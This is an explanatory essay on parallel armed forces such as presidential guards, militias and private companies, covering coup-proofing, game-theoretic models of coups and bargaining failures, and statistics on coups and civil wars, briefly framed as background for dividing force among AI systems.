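# Parallel armed forces that turned on their rulers or on each other, and what they imply for dividing force among AI systems

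## What parallel forces are and why rulers build them

A parallel force is an armed body that the state runs or backs, outside the regular army's chain of command. Examples include presidential guards, militarised police and party militias. Rulers often build such forces because they fear their own soldiers. An army that can defend a government can also remove it, and a second force under separate commanders may stop a coup or at least make officers hesitate to attempt one. But the second force's commanders can also turn on the ruler or the army. In April 2023 Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, which had grown out of government-armed militias, went to war with the Sudanese army. Two months later the Wagner Group, a private company that fought for Russia in Ukraine, sent an armed column towards Moscow.

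Rulers have reason to fear their armies. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counted 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Attempts then became much rarer in Syria and Iraq, and Quinlivan attributes much of the change to the defences that Hafez al-Asad and Saddam Hussein built around themselves. Because his evidence comes from regimes that survived, it shows how the defences worked but is a poor guide to how often they work. In *6+1 Questions*, Erica De Bruin (2021), a political scientist who has compiled the main dataset on the subject, makes the same complaint about many earlier studies, since a researcher who looks only at rulers who stayed in office cannot tell whether the second force kept them there.

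### Coup-proofing, counterbalancing and counterweights

Coup-proofing is anything a ruler does to make a seizure of power by his own armed forces less likely to happen or succeed. Quinlivan found the same few practices in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects. They ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and spent heavily on all of it. They also created a parallel military.

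That last practice is counterbalancing, the form of coup-proofing that sets one armed force against another. In a Hamilton College interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, De Bruin stresses that these forces report to the regime independently of the military command, through an interior ministry or directly to the ruler, and have access to the places that a coup would target. A force that answers only to the president may still be useless against a coup in the capital if it is stationed on a distant border.

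A counterweight is a parallel force strong enough and well enough placed to resist a coup by the army, so only some parallel forces qualify. Quinlivan argues that a counterweight needs enough loyal troops near the centres of government to engage disloyal units there, but need not be as large as the army or able to win a full civil war. It also needs equipment like the army's, so that plotters have to take it seriously, and soldiers who believe they can face the regular units.

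In the 1970s, Saudi planners sent the regular army to military cities along the country's edges and based large units of the National Guard, a separate force with tribal roots, between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard balanced the regular army through its equipment. By the late 1990s it had six divisions to the army's eighteen, but five of its divisions were armoured or mechanised, compared with six of the army's. The Popular Army, the militia of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, was also a parallel force, but it is doubtful that it could have counterbalanced the army. It numbered perhaps 650,000 at one point in the war with Iran, but it had light weapons and little training, and it frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

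How heavily armed a counterweight must be depends on the army it faces, which probably explains part of the disagreement between Quinlivan and De Bruin. Quinlivan argues that a counterweight must be a real military force, and notes that police formations had not managed to balance armies with heavy weapons. De Bruin counts militarised police among the forces that can serve as counterweights. Quinlivan studied three states with large tank forces, whereas De Bruin's data cover 110 countries over fifty years, many of them with much lighter armies.

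### The main types

A presidential or republican guard protects the ruler and the capital against attacks too large for bodyguards to stop, such as one by an army brigade. Its size and duties can change over time. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single large brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980 and had grown to about seven brigades by 1986. The regime sent the original brigade to fight for the Iranian city of Khorramshahr but returned one unit to Baghdad to keep guarding the ruler and the capital.

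Militarised police live at least partly in barracks, carry light military weapons and usually handle riots, borders and terrorism. Militias are looser groups of volunteers or irregulars backed by a party, a village or an ethnic group. Some intelligence services command troops as well as agents. The Soviet KGB, for example, commanded the country's border guards. A service that only collects information can warn of a coup but has no troops to fight it. The last type is a private company that a state pays, arms or directs, such as Wagner. Dwyer (2023), in *What Global Mutiny Trends Can Teach Us About Russia After Prigozhin’s Uprising*, notes that Wagner's men were not members of the state armed forces and that some of their main demands were about staying separate from those forces.

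Much of the literature sorts these bodies by how tightly the government controls them. Böhmelt and Clayton (2016), in *Auxiliary Force Structure*, reserve the word "paramilitary" for forces with a formal place in the state, such as the French Gendarmerie or a presidential guard. They use "pro-government militias" for groups that have at best a semi-official link to the state and much more freedom of action. Between 1981 and 2007, they count 89 states with at least some paramilitary structure, 46 with both kinds of force, only five with militias alone, and 69 with neither. Informal ties are easy to undercount, but Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, found more than 200 of them worldwide.

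A ruler who wants protection from the army tries to fill a parallel force with people who have a special reason to be loyal. The size of that group limits the size of the force. Quinlivan calculated that a community with Iraq's age structure must have more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every man of that age serves. A family or clan can staff a bodyguard, but a ruler who wants several divisions has to recruit well beyond kin and keep those recruits loyal with pay, privilege or patronage.

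Besides loyalty to the ruler, guards, secret police and militias also develop organisational interests of their own over time, distinct from the military's, according to a passage from De Bruin's book quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. These interests are useful to a ruler when the army revolts, because the guard has its own position to lose, but less useful when the ruler wants to cut the guard's budget or merge it into the army.

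### What a parallel force may do in a crisis

Five outcomes cover most of what happens when a parallel force has to choose.

| Outcome | What the parallel force does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by the parallel force | Tries, illegally and openly, to remove the ruler | Burkina Faso's presidential guard, 2015 |
| Mutiny | Disobeys under arms to win concessions, without seeking to remove the ruler | Wagner in June 2023, by its leader's own account |
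| War between the forces | Fights the army in a sustained conflict | Sudan, from April 2023 |
| Standing aside | Neither joins a revolt nor resists it | A guard that stays in barracks while army units arrest the president |
| Loyal service | Obeys the ruler and fights for him if others revolt | Tribal forces that backed Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, against rebels in 1929 |

A loyal force may still fail to save the ruler. In Mali in 2012, soldiers from the Kati barracks removed the government. Members of the presidential guard, the Red Berets, were massacred after a countercoup failed. One outcome can also lead to another, since a coup attempt that neither side wins quickly can become a war. Standing aside is the hardest of the five outcomes to interpret, because a unit that does nothing may be loyal but cut off from its orders, or may be waiting to see who wins.

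The line between a coup attempt and a mutiny is the hardest to draw in practice. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, give the standard definition of a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022), in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, define a mutiny as a collective revolt by troops against lawful authority for primary goals other than political power. The two differ in aim, but an observer on the day sees only the conduct. Soldiers who want back pay and soldiers who want the presidency may both leave their posts, seize a city and drive towards the capital.

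The leaders' statements are of limited help in telling a mutiny from a coup. Mutineers usually insist that they do not want to overthrow anyone, and Dwyer observes that saying so also protects them, because governments have often punished coup leaders much more harshly. A coup leader would therefore have good reason to say the same thing until he had taken power. Publicity is a somewhat better clue, because mutineers want the government and the press to hear their demands, while coup plotters generally prefer secrecy.

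Even that clue fails when aims change. On 23 December 1999 about 50 soldiers in Abidjan, the largest city of Côte d'Ivoire, protested over unpaid bonuses from a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Negotiations broke down, and the protest became a coup against President Henri Konan Bédié. Participants may also have different aims. In Sierra Leone in 1992 enlisted men left the front for the capital, believing they would mutiny over their conditions. Officers later told Dwyer that the mutiny had been a ruse to get the men to join a coup.

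Cases like these are the exception. Of the 159 African mutinies that Schiel and colleagues recorded, only eight, or 5 per cent, grew into a failed or successful coup. That figure is a weak guide to the risk from a rebellious guard, though, because the count leaves out police and other non-military forces, including many that rulers use as counterweights. Dwyer also notes that most mutinies begin in the junior ranks, whereas Wagner's troops advanced and withdrew on the orders of their leader, a man with national standing. A revolt by such a company does not fit neatly under the definition of a mutiny or a coup, since its men are not soldiers of the state and its owner may or may not count as part of the state apparatus.

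Even in hindsight, it is sometimes unclear whether a coup attempt took place. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists of coups and checked the 1,259 entries that lacked exact dates or needed confirmation. They excluded roughly 800. In 171 cases they could not verify that the event had happened, and in 167 there had been no overt challenge to the executive, mostly because the "coup" was only a plot or a rumour. Another 153 were insurgent fighting. Governments also have a motive to make false claims about plots, because an alleged plot can justify a crackdown.

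### Forces built for other reasons

Fear of the army explains only some parallel forces. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2016) argue in *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* that governments have several incentives to arm groups outside the regular forces, including offsetting the risk of a coup. Their examples are as different as Thailand, India and Libya.

Counterinsurgency is another reason, and probably the most common one for militias. Regular armies train mainly for conventional war and rotate their troops, so they often lack the local knowledge to tell insurgents from other villagers. Local recruits have that knowledge and need little training or equipment. Böhmelt and Clayton also describe how governments hand "dirty work", including attacks on civilians, to militias whose informal status lets officials deny responsibility. Their example is the Janjaweed, the Sudanese militias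 from which the Rapid Support Forces later emerged. Similarly, Russia could send Wagner to Syria and parts of Africa while keeping some official distance from the fighting.

A force created for one of these purposes can become a counterweight later if it grows, acquires heavier weapons or moves closer to the capital. It can also grow powerful without anyone having intended it to check the army. When Iraq's prime minister Nouri al-Maliki called on militias to fight the Islamic State, they helped to halt its advance and then used their new power to pursue their own interests. The government had mobilised them to fight an insurgency, not to check its own army, so this case should not be counted as failed counterbalancing.

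To say that a counterweight failed, we therefore need evidence in each case that the ruler created or kept the force at least partly to check the army, and that the force had the strength and position to do so. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) helps with the second point because its dataset separates potential counterweights from other security forces between 1960 and 2010. A ruler's motive is harder to code, and evidence for it usually has to come from the history of the case. The kind of failure also matters, because a larger budget might help a guard that is too weak to stop a coup but make the problem worse if the guard is the one launching it.

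The question now extends to artificial intelligence because machines may replace many of the soldiers and police on whom rulers have depended. Some writers propose dividing those machines among separate suppliers or commands, so that no single system or company controls all of a state's force. That would be a form of counterbalancing, and the history of parallel human forces could help show how it might go wrong.

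## Why a protecting force may attack: the theory

The guardianship dilemma is political scientists' term for the danger that a ruler's own protectors may overthrow him. On the usual view, an outside threat increases this danger because the ruler then needs a larger army, which can more easily take power. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) modeled this reasoning formally in *The Guardianship Dilemma* and found that it leaves out the fact that soldiers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies. A dangerous enemy can therefore make a coup less attractive.

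### A ruler, a general and an enemy

The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler moves first and chooses the general's social group, competence and resources. Resources cost the ruler money, while competence is free. The general gets a benefit, b, from the existing order, on a scale where 0 means death or prison and 1 means being the ruler. Generals from privileged groups have a higher b. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which lowers his payoff by c whether or not it succeeds. Finally, an enemy, either a foreign army or a domestic rebellion, attacks whoever is in power.

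Relative strength decides each fight. The general's strength, s, is his competence multiplied by his resources, and he beats an opponent of strength X with probability s / (s + X). McMahon and Slantchev fix the ruler's own defences against a coup at a strength of 1. A loyal general receives b if he beats the enemy and nothing if he loses. A general who attempts a coup receives 1, but only if he wins both fights. He therefore attempts a coup when

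(chance that the coup succeeds − b) × (chance of beating the enemy) > c.

A stronger enemy lowers the second term but does not change the cost of the coup. For example, suppose that b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and the general is sixteen times as competent as the ruler, which are the values McMahon and Slantchev use for their figures. Suppose also that the general has a strength of 4, so that a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

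| Enemy's strength | Chance of beating the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.80 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.10 | Loyalty |

When the ruler and the general both know the enemy's strength, the model produces no coups, because the ruler can always keep the general weak enough to stay loyal. This sometimes weakens the defence. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler would ideally want a general of strength 3, but that general would revolt. The strongest general who would stay loyal has a strength of about 2.2, so the ruler chooses him, and the chance of beating the enemy falls from 75 to 69 per cent.

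Coups return when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which is likely because watching the enemy is part of the general's job. A ruler who is almost sure that the enemy is strong will give the general a strength of about 4. If the enemy turns out to be weak, the first row of the table applies and the general attacks the ruler. A ruler who is fairly sure that the enemy is weak gives the general little strength, and so is safe from him but poorly defended if the enemy is strong. The risk of a coup therefore comes from disagreement about the threat, and it is small when the threat is large and everyone can see it.

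McMahon and Slantchev infer that coups should be most likely after a long peace, when nothing forces the two sides' estimates to converge, and least likely in a long war. They cite earlier studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises. These findings only weakly support the inference, because an army at war also has fewer opportunities to plot, and no one has directly measured how far the two sides' estimates differ.

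The paper's example of coup leaders inheriting the old ruler's enemies is Mali, where the Tuareg rebellion continued after the 2012 coup. The case supports that point but fits the rest of the argument poorly, because the soldiers seized power during a serious rebellion.

The result that rulers can prevent coups also depends on their control of the general's resources. If the general can pay and arm his own men, the ruler cannot hold the general's strength at 2.2.

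### Betrayal by standing aside

The general in this model has to fight the enemy and gets nothing if he loses. Real soldiers can often let the ruler fall and keep their posts under the next government. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds this option, so soldiers can betray the ruler either by staging a coup or by standing aside during a popular uprising or rebellion. Paine argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because they often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to fight for the old one.

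The algebra in Paine's appendix, *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, makes the choice precise. Let V be what the army gets if the ruler survives and N what it gets under the new regime if it stood aside. If it fights and loses, it keeps only a fraction g of N. With a probability p of defeating the rebels, it prefers fighting to standing aside when

pV + (1 − p)gN ≥ N.

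Suppose N is 0.4 and g is one half. An army with an 80 per cent chance of winning fights if the ruler's survival is worth at least 0.45 to it. If stronger rebels cut that chance to 50 per cent, the ruler's survival must be worth at least 0.60. A stronger enemy therefore makes it harder to keep the army fighting, but also makes a coup less attractive. Paine shows that for an army with middling prospects under the new regime, a coup is the better form of disloyalty when the outside threat is weak, and standing aside is better when the threat is strong.

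The two models give different advice on whom to appoint. McMahon and Slantchev find that rulers should always pick the most competent general available and limit his resources if necessary. Paine finds that rulers prefer a competent army only in narrow circumstances. Much of the disagreement concerns what happens to the soldiers if the ruler loses. If the rebels would destroy the army, standing aside is worth nothing (N is zero), and the army has a reason to fight. Paine therefore expects competent armies to be loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite.

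The same reasoning applies to parallel forces. A presidential guard that everyone identifies with the ruler can expect little from his successors, so it has good reason to defend him. A militia with its own territory and trade may do well under several governments, so it might stand aside in a crisis even though it has no wish to rule.

### What changes with two armed forces

McMahon and Slantchev mention paramilitaries and militias among the defences that a coup has to overcome, but in their model these defences have a fixed strength and always fight. A real parallel force has a commander who can decide not to fight, and the model can be extended to include that choice. The general who faced the strong enemy stayed loyal because loyalty was worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10. If the ruler's defenders stood aside, the coup would be certain to succeed and would be worth 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The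 general therefore attacks if he believes there is more than a one in four chance that they will stand aside.

The parallel force's commander faces a similar calculation, but his main obstacle is the regular army. If he captures the palace and the army stays intact, he has to fight the army next. A strong army can therefore keep a parallel force loyal, much as a foreign enemy can keep an army loyal. This deterrent works only if the commander expects the army to fight, and he may come to think that its officers dislike the ruler too much to defend him.

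A coup is a coordination problem because each armed unit wants to join the winning side and must guess what the others will do. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) model this problem in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. In their model, many people decide simultaneously whether to join a coup, which succeeds if the share who join at least equals the regime's strength. A regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if at least 30 per cent join. People who join gain if the coup succeeds and lose if it fails, while those who stay out neither gain nor lose.

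Joining a coup is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than loss / (gain + loss). If the loss from failure is three times the gain from success, a participant must be more than 75 per cent sure that the coup will succeed. Each person receives a private, imperfect signal of the regime's strength, and joins if the regime looks weaker than a certain cut-off. If everyone knew the regime's exact strength, a regime of middling strength could survive or fall depending only on what people expected each other to do. With sufficiently precise private signals, the model predicts a single outcome.

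This model fits a crowd of junior officers better than two organised forces. Each participant in the model is too small to affect the result, but the commander of a presidential guard may decide it alone, and everyone else will be watching him. The evidence that people behave as the model predicts is also thin. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to the method used in such models to select an outcome.

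Neither of these models treats two organised forces as separate players who can bargain with each other. De Bruin's account of how counterweights defeat coups comes closer, although she makes her argument in words rather than equations.

### Two ways a counterweight defeats a coup

De Bruin's first mechanism is coordination. Senior officers in a single army meet regularly without arousing suspicion, so plotters among them can quietly find out who would join. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, so plotters may have to announce that another force supports them before it has agreed, hoping its commander will then go along.

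Her second mechanism is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot guarantee now that it won't. Suppose the plotters do manage to reach the commander of the presidential guard and promise that his force will keep its position. The new government would have a strong reason to break that promise, because the ousted ruler could use the guard to start a rebellion. Its safest course would be to disband the guard or strip it of its powers. The commander can foresee this, so he resists the coup even if he feels no loyalty to the ruler.

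De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, compared the two mechanisms in sixteen case studies of coup attempts, four of which succeeded. She concluded that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for forces to coordinate. Because the cases are all attempts that took place, they would not show whether poor coordination stops plots before they start. But De Bruin also finds that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts, which makes a large hidden effect less likely.

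Fear of being disbanded also gives a counterweight reason to keep fighting after the first day. If the guard resists and neither side wins quickly, the plotters may offer it generous terms to surrender. The guard has no more reason to believe this offer than the earlier one, and it has now fought against the plotters. It may prefer a long war with a moderate chance of winning to a surrender that leaves it defenseless. In the part of her book that links counterweights to escalation, De Bruin contrasts a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

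Fear of being disbanded makes a force useful against a coup, but it also gives the force a reason to revolt if the ruler threatens to disband it.

### A commitment problem in numbers

A simple example shows why both sides may end up in a war that leaves them worse off. An army and a parallel force dispute something worth 100, such as control of the state's revenue. Fighting would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. The government plans to absorb the parallel force into the regular army and end its separate command, which would greatly reduce the force's chance of winning a later fight.

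| | Parallel force's chance of winning | Value of fighting to the parallel force | Value of fighting to the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.45 | 0.45 × 80 = 36 | 0.55 × 80 = 44 |
| After absorption | 0.10 | 0.10 × 80 = 8 | 0.90 × 80 = 72 |

If a court could enforce a contract between the two sides, both would accept a range of splits. The parallel force would accept any share above 36, and the army would accept any share above 44, which leaves less than 56 for the force. Any split that gives the force between 36 and 56 is therefore better than war for both. If the force gets 40 and the army gets 60, for example, the force gains 4 compared with fighting and the army gains 16.

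Now suppose that no one can enforce the contract and the two sides settle their shares only after the army has absorbed the parallel force. By then the army could get 72 by fighting, so it would accept no less in a settlement. That leaves the force's former members at most 28, and perhaps only 8 if the army bargains hard. Even 28 is less than the 36 that the force expects from fighting today, so its commander attacks now, although both sides would have done better with 40 for the force and 60 for the army. The army may sincerely want to promise 40, but nothing would hold it to that promise once the force is weak.

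A commander who expects to receive only his fighting value after absorption will attack over any fall in his chance of winning. If he expects the best terms the army would accept, he will attack only if the fall is greater than the amount war destroys divided by the amount it leaves, here 20 / 80, or 25 percentage points. In the example the fall is 35 points, so war follows however well he bargains. A more destructive war would make peace easier. If fighting destroyed 40 instead of 20, attacking today would be worth only 27 to the parallel force, and the army would be willing to leave it up to 46 after absorption, so a deal would be possible.

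The example also helps explain how two rival forces can coexist for years. As long as their relative strength stays the same, each can fight if the other takes too much, and this threat maintains the split. An expected change in relative strength brings on the war.

Power can also shift toward the parallel force. Suppose no one plans to absorb the force and it is growing quickly, so that its chance of winning will rise from 45 to 80 per cent. Fighting later would be worth 64 to the force, so it would leave the army at most 36. The army can get 44 by fighting today, so the army would attack. We therefore cannot tell from who fired first whether the force feared absorption or the army feared a growing rival.

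Wars can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the parallel force thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the army thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, they expect 56 and 48 from fighting. No contract would satisfy both, because together they want 104 out of 100. Emily VanMeter, who reviewed De Bruin's book for The Strategy Bridge, notes that it does not fully develop explanations of this kind. Such explanations matter because they call for a different remedy. Better information about relative strength might prevent a war caused by overconfidence, but it would not help with the commander in the example, who already understands his position.

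### Phased absorption and outside guarantors

A slower timetable splits the loss of strength into smaller steps. Suppose the first step cuts the parallel force's chance of winning from 45 to 27.5 per cent. The army could then get 58 by fighting, so it might leave the force as much as 42. That is more than the 36 the force could get by fighting today, and its commander might accept if the process ended there. But the second step cuts the force's chance to 10 per cent, and the most he can then hope for is again 28. If he looks ahead and cares only about the final settlement, he has as much reason to fight now as if the whole loss came in one step.

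Phasing helps if the parallel force receives something at each step that it can keep, such as money, or army ranks that the government could not easily take back. It also helps if the army must do its part of each step before the next begins, because the force's commander can then stop the process while he still has troops to fight with. Discussing army pay under new democracies, McMahon and Slantchev point out that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup gives the government a reason to keep paying. A parallel force has the same kind of protection early in its absorption but loses it as its units disappear, so the last steps are the hardest to make safe.

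A long transition is risky for the army too, because it leaves an armed rival in place. If the rival uses the time to recruit or buy weapons, the army may attack before the rival grows stronger. Because their interests conflict, the two sides are likely to quarrel over deadlines, as they did before the crises in Russia and Sudan.

An outside guarantor, such as a foreign government or a peacekeeping mission, could instead make the original promise credible. Suppose the two sides have agreed on 40 for the parallel force. After absorption, the army could cut this to 8 and gain 32. To deter this, the guarantor has to make the army expect to lose more than 32 by cheating. If the punishment would take 64 from the army, the army has to believe the guarantor is more likely than not to carry it out. The guarantor must also stay until well after absorption, because the army is most tempted to cheat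 once the other force is weak.

The guarantor could also help the parallel force keep some of its strength, for example by insisting that certain units stay together under their own officers. The army would be willing to leave the force 36 after absorption only if the force had at least a 20 per cent chance of winning a later fight. But absorption was supposed to remove this independent strength, so protecting the force in this way would make the merger acceptable but leave it incomplete.

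A foreign patron that backs one side has a very different effect. If it sends weapons that raise the parallel force's chance of winning from 45 to 60 per cent, fighting today becomes worth 48 to the force, which will refuse offers it would previously have accepted. If the patron would lose interest once the force had merged into the army, the force would also have more to lose from absorption.

Generous terms may create new enemies within the regular army. De Bruin found a similar problem in peace agreements that bring former rebels into the state, according to Hamilton College. Power sharing gave people in high positions a new motive for a coup, because they feared losing status. It also gave the former rebels resources that improved their own chances of carrying out a coup. Her examples are Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999. Unlike former rebels, parallel forces have usually fought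 on the government's side, but regular officers may resent sharing ranks and budgets with them just as much.

### Five conditions to look for in the cases

The models and case studies together suggest five conditions that should make a parallel force more likely to revolt. We cannot tell from theory how much each condition matters or how many must be present. Some of the conditions were drawn from well-known revolts, so finding them in those revolts would be a weak test. Checking whether forces that stayed loyal also had them would be more informative.

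1. The force has its own income and supplies. This condition comes mainly from case studies, but the guardianship model helps to explain it. The ruler in that model prevents coups by limiting the general's resources, and cannot do this to a commander who earns his own money and buys his own weapons. A force that depends on the army for ammunition or fuel is easier to restrain, even if it has plenty of cash.

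2. The fighters are loyal to their commander in person. This comes from case studies alone. McMahon and Slantchev, like Paine, treat an armed force as a single player, so they assume that the troops will follow when their leader turns against the ruler. Real troops may refuse, and they are probably less likely to do so if the commander recruited them himself, pays them, or belongs to the same family or tribe.

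3. The force faces a credible threat of absorption or disbandment. Of the five, this follows most directly from the theory, because it is the expected loss of strength in the commitment problem. De Bruin's case studies support the underlying mechanism, although the threat in her argument comes from coup plotters and not from the ruler. In a revolt that fits the theory, the threat should come first, and the commander should have tried to delay it or change its terms before he turned to force.

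4. The force has troops near the seat of power. Quinlivan's study of where Saudi Arabia and Iraq stationed their forces is the main basis for this condition. Distance plays no part in the models, except that troops close to the capital would have a better chance of taking it. The condition should matter more for a coup than for a war between the forces, which can begin in several places at once.

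5. The commander expects other forces to stand aside, or a foreign patron to help him. The expectation about other forces follows from the coordination models, and in the extension worked out above, a one in four chance was enough to change the general's mind. The part about patrons has a weaker basis. The bargaining example shows that foreign help makes a force harder to satisfy, but only case studies can show whether commanders really count on such help when they decide to revolt. Expectations are also hard to observe, and it would be circular to infer them from the revolt itself. Better evidence would come from before the revolt, such as contacts with army officers or deliveries of foreign weapons.

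## What the cross-national statistics show

Statistical studies compare many countries over many years, including the uneventful years that histories of famous revolts leave out. Most studies of parallel forces test whether a second force protects the ruler from his army, so they offer only indirect evidence on how often the second force itself revolts.

### What happens to coups when there is a counterweight

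De Bruin's dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries. She built it from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, press reports and memoirs of coup participants. It records who supervises each force, who serves in it, what equipment it has and where it operates. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, objected that older datasets used inconsistent criteria for including a force and covered too few countries and years.

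De Bruin's best-supported result is that coups succeed less often against rulers who have counterweights. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge, so a counterweight could lower the rate considerably. De Bruin also checked whether military strength could explain the result, since a weak army may be easier to counterbalance and its coups easier to survive. She found that military strength correlated only weakly with both coup success and counterbalancing.

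*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader significantly increased a coup's chance of success. A guard that holds the palace gates for a few hours, or gets the ruler out of the city, might therefore defeat a coup without having to beat the army. Being so close to the ruler would also let a disloyal guard seize him before anyone else could respond.

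De Bruin found that rulers with counterweights faced no fewer coup attempts than rulers without them. This is surprising, because plotters who face a lower chance of success should try less often. Her explanation, in the Hamilton College interview, is that counterbalancing also causes resentment and anger in the armed forces. If a second force makes a coup harder but gives officers a new reason to attempt one, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

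De Bruin found that the odds of a coup attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. This is compatible with the previous result because rulers rarely create new forces. If a gendarmerie has existed for forty years, all forty count as years with a counterweight, but only one counts as the year after its creation. The timing also fits the bargaining model in which an army attacks a growing rival before the rival becomes too strong.

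The type of force may matter too. In De Bruin's data, new popular militias and new intelligence services increased the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Many intelligence services have few or no troops, so officers may object to being watched, or to losing influence, as much as to facing an armed rival.

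The statistics don't show that a new presidential guard is safe. Dividing the data leaves fewer cases of each type, so a real effect can be too small or too rare to detect. Ghana's failed attempt at counterbalancing in the 1960s, one of De Bruin's cases, involved a presidential guard.

### When a coup attempt becomes a war

Her last main result is that coup attempts are not particularly likely to lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight increases the risk. Just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths (De Bruin 2019, *Will there be blood*).

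De Bruin wrote in her 2016 project description that around 25 per cent of civil wars begin with splits in the state's security forces after a failed coup. This is compatible with the finding that coup attempts seldom lead to war, because her figure is a share of civil wars, not of coup attempts. Suppose that a region had 200 coup attempts and 40 civil wars. If a quarter of the wars began with a failed coup, that would be ten wars, and only 5 per cent of the coup attempts would have led to one.

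The 25 per cent figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many civil wars pit an army against a parallel force. It also counts wars in which the army itself split, and it leaves out wars that began without a coup attempt, such as one that starts when an army and a militia quarrel over a merger.

The figure does suggest a drawback to successful counterbalancing. These wars start after failed coups, and counterweights make coups more likely to fail. A ruler who builds a guard may therefore exchange some quick changes of government for a smaller number of long wars. That may suit him, since he would have lost office in the coup, but it is probably bad for most other people in the country.

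### Civil conflict in Africa

Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, looked at civil conflict more generally, using 1,104 country-years of data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. To measure coup-proofing, he used the political scientists Pilster and Böhmelt's count of ground forces capable of deterring a coup. The count leaves out navies and air forces without ground troops, because they could hardly stop a coup or carry one out. The outcome was whether at least one new civil conflict began that year.

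Powell estimated the yearly risk for an otherwise typical country, with median income, population, terrain and other characteristics. The last column below adds the ten-year risk his figures imply if the yearly risk stays constant.

| Effective ground forces | Risk of a new civil conflict in a year | Risk of at least one over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
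| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

These figures are imprecise. In Powell's model, each extra force multiplies the odds of a new conflict by about 1.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.06 to 2.8 when standard errors are grouped by country. He calculated the errors in seven ways, and the result was significant at the 5 per cent level in four of them and only at the 10 per cent level in the other three. With the largest errors, the interval runs from just under 1 to about 3.1, where a multiplier of 1 would mean no effect. The risk in the table rises more steeply with each added force largely because a model of this type multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step, so we should not take this as a finding that the fourth force is more dangerous than the second.

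Powell's outcome is also broad, covering any armed conflict between a government and another party, over government or territory, that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. This includes separatist revolts in remote provinces and coups with enough deaths. To reduce the overlap between coups and conflicts, Powell controlled for whether the country had a coup attempt in the same year. The risk of a new conflict was 7.7 per cent in years with an attempt and 1.3 per cent in years without one, but he warns that the difference is probably exaggerated because some of the coups and conflicts are the same event.

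He argues that rulers who fear coups weaken the regular army, which then cannot suppress rebels. This explanation for the main result has little to do with guards that revolt. Separate forces coordinate badly. When Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fought rebels in its Shaba province, its air force accidentally bombed its own ground troops. Rulers also divert weapons and money to the favoured force. President Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone gave his Internal Security Unit modern weapons and Cuban advisers and eventually disarmed the regular army. And rulers may be reluctant to risk the favoured force in battle. Zaire's Mobutu Sese Seko refused to send his presidential division to fight in Shaba or in the first Congo War, although it had better training and resources than the army.

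In each of these examples, the parallel force stayed loyal and the danger came from someone else, so the table can't be used to estimate the chance that a guard will go to war with the army. Powell's total includes wars of that kind, but an increase in ordinary insurgencies alone could produce the whole result.

### Does counterbalancing cause the danger or follow from it?

Powell cites a large study in which Belkin and Schofer found that regimes at higher risk of a coup have more coup-proofing units. If that risk leads rulers to build new forces, coups will tend to follow new forces even when the forces do nothing to provoke them.

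An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of 10,000 country-years, 2,000 are under rulers in danger and 8,000 under safe rulers. The yearly risk of a coup attempt is 15 per cent for a ruler in danger and 3 per cent for a safe one, and creating a new force changes neither risk. Rulers in danger create a new force in 20 per cent of their years, and safe rulers in 2.5 per cent.

| | Years after a new force | Other years |
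|---|---|---|
| Rulers in danger | 60 attempts in 400 years | 240 attempts in 1,600 years |
| Safe rulers | 6 attempts in 200 years | 234 attempts in 7,800 years |
| All rulers | 66 in 600, or 11% | 474 in 9,400, or 5% |

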